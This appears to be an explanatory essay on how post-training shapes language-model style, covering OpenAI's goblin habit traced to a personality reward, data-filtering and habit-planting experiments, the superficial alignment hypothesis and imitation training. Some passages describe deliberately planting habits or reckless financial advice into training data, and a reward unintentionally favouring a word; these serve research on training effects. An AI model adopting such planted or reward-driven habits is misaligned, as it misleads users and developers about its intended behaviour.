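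Preference training could also turn an uncommon kind of story into a common one. A standard result, which Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use to explain such side effects, gives the model that best satisfies the training objective:

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, *r* is the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Because the reward is in the exponent, a small difference in reward can have a large effect. Suppose 4% of a model's stories have a lighthouse, and those stories earn 4β more reward than the others. Their odds rise by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55, and they become 69% of the output. Real training stops short of this ideal solution, but the calculation shows why a word's share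 of the training text doesn't limit its share of the output, and why researchers also need to look at the rewards.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit in ChatGPT, which had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. OpenAI could trace the habit because it had its own reward scores. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, though OpenAI gives no absolute rates. Nobody there found the level alarming at the time, but the increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for a cause.

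The first clue was that goblin mentions were concentrated in one ChatGPT setting. Users could choose a personality, and one of these, "Nerdy", came with a hidden instruction to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as other responses. If the models had simply picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across settings.

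The instruction itself explains some of this, because asking for playful language encourages odd metaphors. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality had, without OpenAI's knowledge, given higher scores to the answers with those words.

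That reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet mentions of goblins also increased without it, and by nearly the same proportion. The absolute increase could still be much smaller. If mentions had doubled from 2% to 4% of Nerdy answers and from 0.02% to 0.04% of ordinary ones (these percentages are also invented), both would have grown by the same proportion, but very few ordinary users would notice. Because the reward had not encouraged goblins in ordinary answers, OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the others.

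SFT then let the habit grow from one model to the next. Developers often reuse answers from reinforcement learning as SFT examples. If some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more often, and some of its answers can end up in later training data. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate, which a word count alone could not have shown, because someone has to check whether the question was about frogs.

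OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in the reasoning version of GPT-5.4. We can learn little about training from that drop, because OpenAI had changed which instructions users could select, not the model. GPT-5.5 is more informative because its released version never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so we would expect this if the habit had passed through the training data. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in its Codex instructions to avoid goblins. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. Because it made both changes at once, we won't be able to tell which was responsible if the goblins disappear.

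In the goblin case, OpenAI wanted a playful tone, but its reward also favoured a particular word that often came with that tone. A reward for clear or friendly answers could favour headings or exclamation marks in the same way, and other developers' models could then pick up these habits through SFT.

### What each method can show

Counting how often a phrase appears in the training data can sometimes rule out a source. Pythia didn't learn the phrase "as an AI language model" from the Pile, because the Pile doesn't contain it. A high count is less conclusive, since a model may not pick up a frequent phrase, or may learn the habit from examples that express it in other words. Searches can miss such examples. One of Šekrst's search patterns, for instance, would miss output that describes the model as just a computer.

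Checkpoints show when a habit appeared. OLMo 2's self-description, for example, changed during SFT, not over the four trillion tokens before it. But each stage introduces many things at once, including new subjects and the chat template, so knowing the stage doesn't identify which examples were responsible.

A reward audit shows which of two answers training favoured, and neither a count nor a checkpoint can show that. But the answers OpenAI compared probably differed in more than one word. The ones with goblins may have been funnier throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour humour. OpenAI could test this by replacing the goblin in each answer with something ordinary, leaving the rest unchanged, and scoring the answer again.

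To prove that certain data caused a habit, researchers need to remove that data, retrain the model from the same checkpoint, and see whether the habit weakens. They also need to train a second model with an equal amount of randomly chosen data removed, because training on less data of any kind can weaken a habit. None of the three investigations reports this experiment. Researchers have tried it on other habits, with mixed results.

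### Removing the data and retraining

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested data filtering on seven habits of Olmo 3, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the midtrained 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 of Olmo 3's SFT examples. They used several methods to score how much each example was likely to encourage each habit, including having a language model read every example. Then they removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and trained again.

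For most habits, removing the most suspect examples worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet the model still validated feelings when trained without the most suspect 10%. Deleting the bold markers from the training examples did not reduce the share of answers with bold type, although a reader reported after a quick replication that it helped when applied to the right examples. Refusal was the clear exception, and declined when Rosser and Lee removed the examples that encouraged it.

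Rosser and Lee's scoring methods were not the problem, since one of them worked in a separate test. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and a model trained on the mix gave harmful answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that the language model rated most suspect reduced this to zero, compared with 13.9% after removing examples at random. Filtering therefore works when a habit comes from a distinct set of examples and nothing else in training supports it.

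Bold type and reassurance don't meet that condition in Olmo 3. When Rosser and Lee trained the model on coding problems alone, it still showed most of the seven habits, though bold type and reassurance were less prominent and refusal did not increase. They think midtraining had already taught the model an assistant character with these habits, and that almost any SFT data could bring it out. Consistent with this, filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a version of Olmo without midtraining. They used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, on about 1% of the data, so the full process might give a different result.

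A failed removal is therefore hard to interpret. The suspect data may have had no influence, or it may have been one of several sources that were each sufficient. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes an experiment that helps separate these cases by replacing the suspect responses and keeping their prompts. Gemini models sometimes refuse to believe that the year is 2026. The researchers trained a Gemini base model on responses to 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data. The base model acquired this confusion when a finished Gemini model had written the responses, but not when the researchers used Olmo's original responses, which came from other companies' models.

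Dropping the 734 prompts for which either the Gemini or the Olmo response mentioned a date had almost no effect on the confusion. Replacing only the Gemini responses to these prompts with the Olmo ones removed it, even though Gemini had written the rest of the training data. After the deletion, the model presumably still generalized from the remaining Gemini answers to the confused way of handling dates. The replacements gave it examples of how to handle dates differently. Rewriting suspect answers in another style may therefore be a better test of where a style comes from than deleting them.

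Preference data has given clearer results. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined OLMo 2 7B. During DPO, the model became more willing to carry out harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Removing the 30,000 most suspect of the 378,000 preference pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs instead gave a 78% reduction. The model had refused these requests after SFT, so its earlier training could not restore the habit once the pairs were gone.

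### Planting a habit on purpose

Researchers can also add a habit to clean data and see whether the trained model picks it up. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in Olmo 3's SFT data to include goblins. For 5% of the DPO prompts, they wrote new pairs in which the preferred answer included a goblin and the rejected one was neutral. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the modified data. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which summarises the same research, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, in unrelated contexts.

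So a habit in one example out of twenty can spread to half of a model's answers. That makes Hamilton and Mimno's 3.8% look less puzzling, and it supports OpenAI's view that a habit can spread well beyond the prompts it was learned from. It doesn't show that ChatGPT's goblins came about this way, because the planted goblins were deliberate and probably much more consistent. It also can't separate the effects of the two stages, because Bhalla and colleagues planted goblins in both. They did this because preference training can hardly strengthen something that a model almost never writes.

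They also planted formality and cheerfulness, which are closer to the ordinary assistant tone, and the model learned these too. They tried four methods of suppressing a planted habit during DPO. In one, the training prompt asks for the habit, so that the model is less likely to adopt it when nobody asks. Another lowers the reward for any answer that shows the habit. Both substantially reduced the habits. Filtering out the tokens that carried a habit was less reliable for broad traits, probably because a cheerful tone, unlike a habit of mentioning goblins, isn't tied to particular words.

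Researchers could run the same experiments on the habits in the three investigations. They could rewrite the 1,737 uses of "as an AI language model" and similar statements in OLMo 2's SFT data, then retrain its 1-billion-parameter model at modest cost. There is some reason to expect a clear answer, since the base model's predictions stayed flat until SFT and no earlier stage seems to have made the phrase a default. For the stories, they could give Olmo's fictional characters a wider range of names and jobs in one model's SFT data and in another's DPO pairs, then ask both models for a story. The goblins would be harder to test because only OpenAI has the data. It would need to train one model without the Nerdy reward and another without the creature examples, keeping everything else the same.

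## How little supervised fine-tuning is needed to produce the style

If a habit in one training example out of twenty can spread to half of a model's answers, a whole style might need very few examples. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining. Under this hypothesis, alignment, their term for the training that follows, teaches the model which of the formats from pretraining to use when answering users. They therefore reasoned that a rather small set of examples should be enough.

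The hypothesis combines the claim that style takes little training to teach with the claim that post-training teaches nothing else. These claims need separate evidence. A thousand examples might give a model an assistant's manner while a million more made it much better at mathematics, in which case only the first claim would be true. Both supporters and critics have sometimes treated evidence about the first claim as evidence about the second. The hypothesis is still influential, and *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a dominant perspective.

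### LIMA's thousand examples

To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. They wanted the responses to be similar in style and the prompts to be as varied as possible. In early trials, the model did better when answers consistently began by acknowledging the question, so they wrote many of their own answers that way. They wrote full or partial refusals for the 13 prompts that were toxic or malicious.

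Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts.

| Compared with | LIMA preferred | Neither clearly better | Other model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Google's Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The ranking covers systems from April 2023, so it is now out of date. The comparison with Alpaca is still interesting because Alpaca's fine-tuning set was 52 times as large as LIMA's. LLaMA's web text also predates ChatGPT, so LIMA can't simply have been reproducing ChatGPT's answers from its pretraining data.

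Zhou and colleagues used a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to test which properties of the examples mattered. ChatGPT graded the model's answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6.

- **Quality:** The model scored about half a point higher with 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers than with 2,000 unfiltered ones.
- **Diversity:** Stack Exchange's varied questions gave better results than the same number of wikiHow articles, whose titles all ask how to do something.
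- **Quantity:** Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold made no difference.

The quality result partly reflects style, since the filters removed short answers and answers in the first person. ChatGPT may have preferred the remaining answers because they read more like its own. The diversity result is weaker for a different reason, which the researchers acknowledge, because the two websites differ in more than the variety of their questions.

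Even fewer examples were enough to teach some skills. LIMA's training data contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and in live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After training with 30 extra dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. In another test, the model could produce text with a complex structure only when its training data included six extra examples.

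LIMA's published answers suggest that it learned formatting and tone more reliably than how to answer as an AI assistant. When a parent asked how to help a gifted six-year-old make friends, it opened with praise for the child, gave a bulleted list and closed with encouragement. But when a user asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food, LIMA replied that it had used Benadryl to quiet dogs before. A helpful person on a forum might answer that way, but the answer is unsafe. Filtering out first-person Stack Exchange answers kept forum users' anecdotes out of the training data but did not train the model to present itself as an AI.

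### What the human comparison left out

*MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that Zhou and colleagues reported no standard benchmark scores. Zhou and colleagues had also emphasised that LIMA's responses were equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, counting ties. The essay used a simple statistical model to split the ties, and estimated that people would choose LIMA over GPT-4 only 29% of the time and over text-davinci-003 54% of the time.

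The essay also criticised the safety test. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The researchers had written most of the test prompts themselves and did not report how safely the other models answered the sensitive ones, so there was nothing to compare these figures with.

One commenter defended the human comparison, arguing that many benchmarks are badly designed or have leaked into training data, and added that GPT-4 was very hard to compete with. The defence is reasonable if the question is whether people like LIMA's answers, since a knowledge benchmark would not measure whether a model sounds like an assistant. But the claim that post-training teaches *only* style implies that further training would add no ability, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure ability separately from preference.

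### Training on answers without questions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed parts of ordinary SFT to test which were necessary. They first removed the instructions, leaving *P* in the SFT loss empty apart from the chat markers. A model might train on a recipe for tiramisu, for example, without a request for one. They called this response tuning.

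They applied response tuning to Llama 2 7B and an early OLMo model using LIMA's data, which by then had 1,030 examples. A model judge compared each response-tuned model with the same base model after ordinary SFT on the same data, correcting for length. The response-tuned models won 43.3% of comparisons for Llama and 43.7% for OLMo, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The untouched base models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

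A little fine-tuning appears to be enough because base models can already match answers to instructions. Hewitt and colleagues tested how often models gave an instruction's real answer a higher probability than an answer to a different instruction. Llama's base model did so in 80.4% of cases, and the instruction-tuned version in 77.4%. The base model fails to answer because it gives a still higher probability to text that isn't an answer.

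Response tuning, which trains a model on answers alone, can make a base model answer questions. Suppose that after the question "How do I boil an egg?", a base model gives a weight of 0.9 to another forum question, 0.009 to instructions for boiling eggs and 0.0001 to advice about tax. If response tuning makes everything that looks like an answer 1,000 times as likely, the weights become 0.9, 9 and 0.1. The egg instructions now have 90% of the total, although the training never connected them to the question.

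Hewitt and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. Just under 10% of the responses began by restating the question, which could have taught the connection indirectly, but OLMo's win rate was still 43.3% after they rewrote those openings. The template's labels, "user" and "assistant", might also have signaled the task to the model. Replacing them with "A" and "B" reduced Llama's win rate only to 41.8%.

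### Training on a single task

A response-tuned model is still trained on a thousand good examples of how an assistant writes. Hewitt and colleagues removed these examples too. They fine-tuned each model on one narrow task, then gave it general requests. The table shows how often each model beat the version trained on the LIMA data.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
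| None (base model) | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Python code | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained only on poems gave a short explanation in prose. The exception was models trained on chess, which answered nearly everything with a chess game, perhaps because the opening moves are so predictable that the models learned to produce them whatever the request.

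These datasets share with ordinary SFT only the pattern of a request, a fitting response and an end marker. For most of them, that pattern was enough to make a base model attempt the task it was given. OLMo's results are especially useful because its developers did not deliberately include instruction data in pretraining. The results support selection theories, since the models gave kinds of answers that were absent from their fine-tuning data.

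The training format affected other answers only in small ways. The mathematics model ended ordinary answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training solutions had. A model trained on recipes, which all start with a list of ingredients marked by hyphens, began its answer about the states with a hyphen. Generally, the mathematics model wrote in the style of its training data only when a question resembled a school mathematics problem.

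These results show more about answering requests than about sounding like an assistant. The single-task models lost more than two-thirds of their comparisons with the LIMA-trained models, but the judge did not score style separately, so we don't know how much of the gap was due to style. Rosser and Lee's coding-only model showed most of the assistant habits they measured, but it had already been through midtraining.

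### Three rules written by hand

Hewitt and colleagues then did without training altogether. They wrote rules that give each possible next token *w* a score *r*, and combined the scores with the base model's probabilities after the preceding text *x*:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\,e^{r(w,x)}$$

A score of +1 makes a token 2.7 times as likely relative to a token with a score of zero, and a score of −5 makes it about 150 times less likely. They used three rules:

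1. Raise the score of the end marker steadily as the response grows. After 100 tokens its score is 6, which makes stopping about 400 times as likely as the base model would have made it.
2. Change the scores of 15 tokens by a fixed amount. The rule lowers "I", "We", "What", "should" and some characters used in the chat markers. It raises asterisks, hyphens, hash signs, line breaks and the exclamation mark.
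3. Subtract 1.5 from the score of every token that has already appeared.

With these rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons against its LIMA-trained version, about as many as the best single-task model. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the stopping rule, 14.3% without the repetition penalty, and 16.3% without the changes to the 15 tokens.

The second rule crudely imitates assistant style. It favors asterisks, hyphens and hash signs, which produce lists and headings, and exclamation marks, which the researchers included for positivity, according to a comment in their code. Yet removing this rule hurt performance less than removing any other. The rule also lowers the probability of "I", "We" and "should" to stop the base model from refusing by mistake, and the researchers did not test the formatting tokens alone.

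The researchers adjusted the rules by hand until they worked well on a separate set of 56 instructions. This shows that a simple change can turn a base model into a passable assistant, though SFT may make a quite different change. The quality was also limited. The researchers published three answers and considered only one of them, an explanation of kickball, really good.

### Scores that keep rising

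All these results concern the cost of getting an answer in roughly the right form. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether post-training teaches anything else. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on growing sets of examples and measured accuracy on mathematics, coding, questions that take several steps of reasoning, and instructions with checkable constraints. The scores followed a power law:

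$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

*P* is the score in percent, *D* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66. The curve gives about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by 1.35.

The law can't hold indefinitely, because this curve would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples. The curve was nearly flat when the same model was trained on Dolly, the set of general instructions written by Databricks employees. There *b* was 21.12, so ten times as much data raised the model's instruction-following score by only about 12%. Dolly is the closest of these datasets to ordinary chat, so its flatter curve fits the idea that chat behaviour needs little data, while mathematics benefits from much more.

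Raghavendra and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the models' mistakes. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, whereas reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. "Formatting" here meant breaking a problem into smaller questions and marking the final answer correctly, rather than sounding like an assistant. Still, the base model didn't reliably produce this layout unprompted, and very few examples were enough to teach it.

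One of their tests compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. GPT-4o, given the same judging instructions that Zhou and colleagues used, preferred the LIMA version's answer on 84.4% of problems and the mathematics version's on 0.24%. So on more than two-thirds of the problems, the judge preferred a wrong answer written in a chatbot's style.

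On the multi-step questions, the judge preferred the more accurate version, the one with task training, by 57% to 20%. But the mathematics result, where a thousand examples were enough to mislead the judge, supports the claim that a model can learn style from little data. It also shows why a preference test like LIMA's can't tell us whether a model has learned all it needs.

SFT can also teach facts. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after the model's training data ended. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's accuracy on direct questions from 8% to 65%, but it reached only 37% on questions that required a further step, such as naming the father of the singer in the news. A model that had first been fine-tuned on multi-step reasoning reached 81% on the direct questions and 55% on the others. These results refute the view that fine-tuning can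 only reveal what a model already knows. They don't refute the weaker original claim that pretraining supplies *almost* all knowledge, because a hundred facts are few compared with what a model learns in pretraining.

Developers now use SFT to teach far more than conversational style. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes it as the stage that equips the model with reasoning and software engineering skills as well as conversation. By contrast, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists examples about the model's own identity at less than 0.5% of the SFT mixture. Like the 290 identity prompts that Olmo's developers wrote, that small share suggests that teaching a model its identity doesn't take much data, although it shows only how much the developers used, not how much they needed.

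### Retraining only the output layer

Another way to separate style from ability is to restrict which parts of a model can change. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by restyling its choice of tokens, without changing how it relates the tokens in a text to each other. Most of a language model's layers do that relating. The last one, the output layer, only converts the result into a score for each possible next token:

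$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

Here *h* is the base model's internal state after all the earlier layers, and *W* is its original output layer. The researchers kept the earlier layers and *W* fixed and trained only the adjustment Δ*W* to bring the base model's predictions as close as possible to the chat version's. The table compares the results for Llama 2 with two alternatives, URIAL (the fixed prompt of Lin and colleagues) and LIMA's examples.

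| Model | School mathematics (GSM) | Truthful and informative (TruthfulQA) | Unsafe answers (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| 7B with URIAL | 4.9% | 41% | 7% |
| 7B trained on LIMA | 5.8% | 42% | 84% |
| 7B with adjusted output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| 13B with adjusted output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
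| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

Adjusting the output layer was enough to eliminate unsafe answers. On average, it recovered 78% of the chat version's improvement on TruthfulQA but only 58% of its improvement on mathematics. The adjusted model matched the chat version most closely in the first ten or so tokens of a response.

In one published example, the adjusted model had to find the total cost of some pastries. It set out the calculation clearly and got each part right, but added 204, 160 and 330 to make 894, while the chat version gave the correct total, 694. Adding the numbers correctly requires relating them to each other, and the researchers had frozen the layers that do this. The clear layout probably still helped with mathematics, since the adjusted model's score was well over three times the base model's.

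The safety figures show that a model can learn an assistant's format without learning to refuse. Training on LIMA made the 7-billion-parameter model less safe than its base version, presumably because it became more likely to answer whatever it was asked. LIMA has 13 refusals among 1,000 examples, and URIAL has one among three. The proportion of refusals may matter more than the number, although LIMA is used for fine-tuning and URIAL for prompting, which work differently.

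Changing only the output layer of Llama 2 7B still involves about 131 million weights, and the training signal came from a chat model that had already been through RLHF. The experiment shows where in the network the change can be made, but not how few examples a developer would need to make it.

### Form first, ability later

If SFT mainly teaches form, it should help a model use an ability in conversation without strengthening the ability itself. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found roughly this pattern when testing how well OLMo 2 models track objects in a story. Instruction tuning raised accuracy on explicit questions by up to 52.4 percentage points. On an implicit test, which didn't ask the models a question, tuning brought no improvement, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Apparently, the models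 could already follow the story, and tuning taught them to answer questions about it.

The examples may not even need to be correct. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on eight examples with wrong arithmetic, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Each example had the layout they wanted, with some working between two tags and then an answer. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real school mathematics problems. It solved 69.3% of the test problems within two attempts, compared with 60.7% when the SFT stage used correct worked solutions and 35.0% without SFT.

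The lead over correct solutions is less certain than it looks, because eight examples with *correct* sums led to only 60.9%. But most of the larger sets of minimal examples beat the full solutions, and all of them beat skipping SFT. Without SFT, the model's working was poorly formatted, and Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT supplies the form and reinforcement learning supplies the reasoning.

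SFT affected reasoning before reinforcement learning began. After SFT alone, accuracy was 43.6% when the training solutions were correct, and 13.8% on average when every one contained an error. The models had copied the faulty reasoning along with the layout, and reinforcement learning then corrected the reasoning. The result strengthens the case that models can learn a layout from only a handful of examples. It is weak support for the claim that post-training teaches only style, since reinforcement learning is part of post-training and made the model much better at mathematics.

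### Measuring superficiality in bits

A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that reinforcement learning merely brought out a mathematical ability the base model already had. The original wording can't settle this, because it never says what counts as having an ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* offers a definition that can be measured. The complexity of a task *T* at a target score δ, for someone who has the model weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

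$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

The program contains everything needed to adapt the model, namely a short script and any prompt, training examples or extra weights it uses. The model and standard software libraries don't count toward the program's length. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks that would be complex without the model need only a short program with it.

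The program can store its text in a form compressed using the model. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes up −log₂ *p* bits. A list marker with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, while a cheerful opening word with probability one in a thousand takes about 10. Apart from the unit, this equals the token's term in the SFT loss. A style that is already fairly likely under the base model therefore takes very little information to specify.

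The researchers tried to find short programs using prompts, fine-tuning on small sets of examples, and small sets of added weights. They used checkpoints of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 from before midtraining, which avoided the instruction data developers add at that stage.

| Model and task | Score reached | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, school mathematics | 72.2% | 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) |
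| Olmo 3 32B, school mathematics | 78.4% | About 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 | 3,992 bits (about half a kilobyte) |
| All three models, instruction following | Highest score found | Slightly over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference. In the shortest mathematics program, the script takes up about 3,700 bits, which leaves only about 650 bits, or about 80 bytes, for the compressed prompt. Prompts gave the shortest programs, small training sets did better at medium lengths, and added weights gave the longest programs.

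This definition connects arguments that had seemed unrelated. LIMA's small dataset, URIAL's prompt and the three rules of Hewitt and colleagues are all short programs. The power law of Raghavendra and colleagues also fits, because the program length needed depends on the target score. In the table, half a kilobyte is enough for 72% on mathematics, while another six points take about 300 times as much. Both sides were therefore right about the target they had in mind. The researchers deliberately set no threshold for what counts as short, so the definition describes how the required length changes with the target score instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

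The definition also changes how the output-layer experiment can be interpreted. When the researchers adapted Olmo 3 7B by training only its output layer, the resulting program was neither short nor accurate compared with their others. They see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if it can be accessed by training the last layer alone.

But this version of the hypothesis is no longer about style. A half-kilobyte prompt counts as superficial even if it makes a model much better at mathematics. Low complexity is therefore evidence that adaptation takes little information, but not that it changes only style.

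Measurements on finished models are evidence that post-training does more. Before post-training, SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score, 58.4%. After post-training, it reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The researchers interpret this mainly as post-training making existing ability easier to reach. That explains the shorter programs, but not why the researchers found no program that raised the earlier model's score to 82.8%. Such a program may exist, because nobody can prove that a program is the shortest or best possible. Post-training also included training data for this same test, which would help a model whether or not it already had the ability.

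Nobody has yet measured the complexity of assistant style. Researchers could measure it as the length of the shortest program whose answers readers take for a chatbot's 90% of the time. If the base model needed an average of 2 bits per token of training text, which is only a guess, LIMA's whole dataset would fit into about 190 kilobytes, compared with 850 megabytes for Olmo 3's Instruct SFT data. Measuring formatting, tone and framing separately would show whether a model needs more information to speak consistently as an AI than to write a list.

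## How closely models fine-tuned on open data match the assistants they copy

A developer can copy an assistant's style without specifying it, because an existing chatbot can generate examples. In imitation training, the developer sends prompts to one model, the teacher, saves its responses, and fine-tunes another model, the student, on them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) explains that the loss is the ordinary SFT loss, with the teacher's responses as the targets. The student learns only from the text of those responses, not from the teacher's training data, reward model or word probabilities.

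Alpaca and Vicuna made the method popular in 2023. Both are fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA. Alpaca was trained on outputs from text-davinci-003, and Vicuna on outputs from ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed it reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and many people in the technology industry concluded that closed models would soon lose their advantage.

### Confident answers with wrong facts

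Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitations of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens. For broad imitation, they combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT responses from a research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. For narrow imitation, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

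About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers left out coding requests because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, though those requests might have exposed a weaker model's mistakes most easily. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, but using a larger base model did improve them.

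The benchmark results were much worse. Broad imitation did not improve on the base model in any test, including those of general knowledge and programming. The table shows the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Student | No imitation | Broad imitation | Narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Some of the difference between the columns is probably due to format. The test counts an answer only if it exactly matches the reference, so a model that has learned to write paragraphs can lose points even when its facts are right. The narrow training set, by contrast, had answers a few words long. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that conversational training data conflicts with this kind of test. But a format penalty would not explain why the students failed to catch up on the other benchmarks.

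Style had misled the crowd workers. To measure how closely the student models had copied ChatGPT's style, the researchers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also compared two ChatGPT answers to each prompt. Because ChatGPT's answers vary, the similarity between them is a realistic ceiling for the student models.

| Measure | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
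|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The student had picked up the authoritative tone by 20 million tokens, but it kept getting better at using lists where ChatGPT did, up to 150 million tokens. LIMA's thousand examples, about 750,000 tokens, were enough to make a model write lists, but learning when a particular teacher uses them seems to take far more data.

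In one published example, the student explained a machine learning technique with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its content was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues warn that imitating a stronger model can encourage such errors. Suppose a teacher's response gives the year a bridge opened, and the student has never learned that fact. The loss still falls when the student writes a definite year there, so training rewards it for stating a date confidently whether or not it has any basis for one.

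### How far later open recipes have come

Gudibande and colleagues recommended building better base models, and thought that closing the gap by imitation would take enormous datasets. Open developers have since built better base models and used far larger datasets. The SFT data behind Olmo 3 Instruct, including data from the earlier reasoning stage, is more than 300 times as large as the biggest imitation set in their 2023 study.

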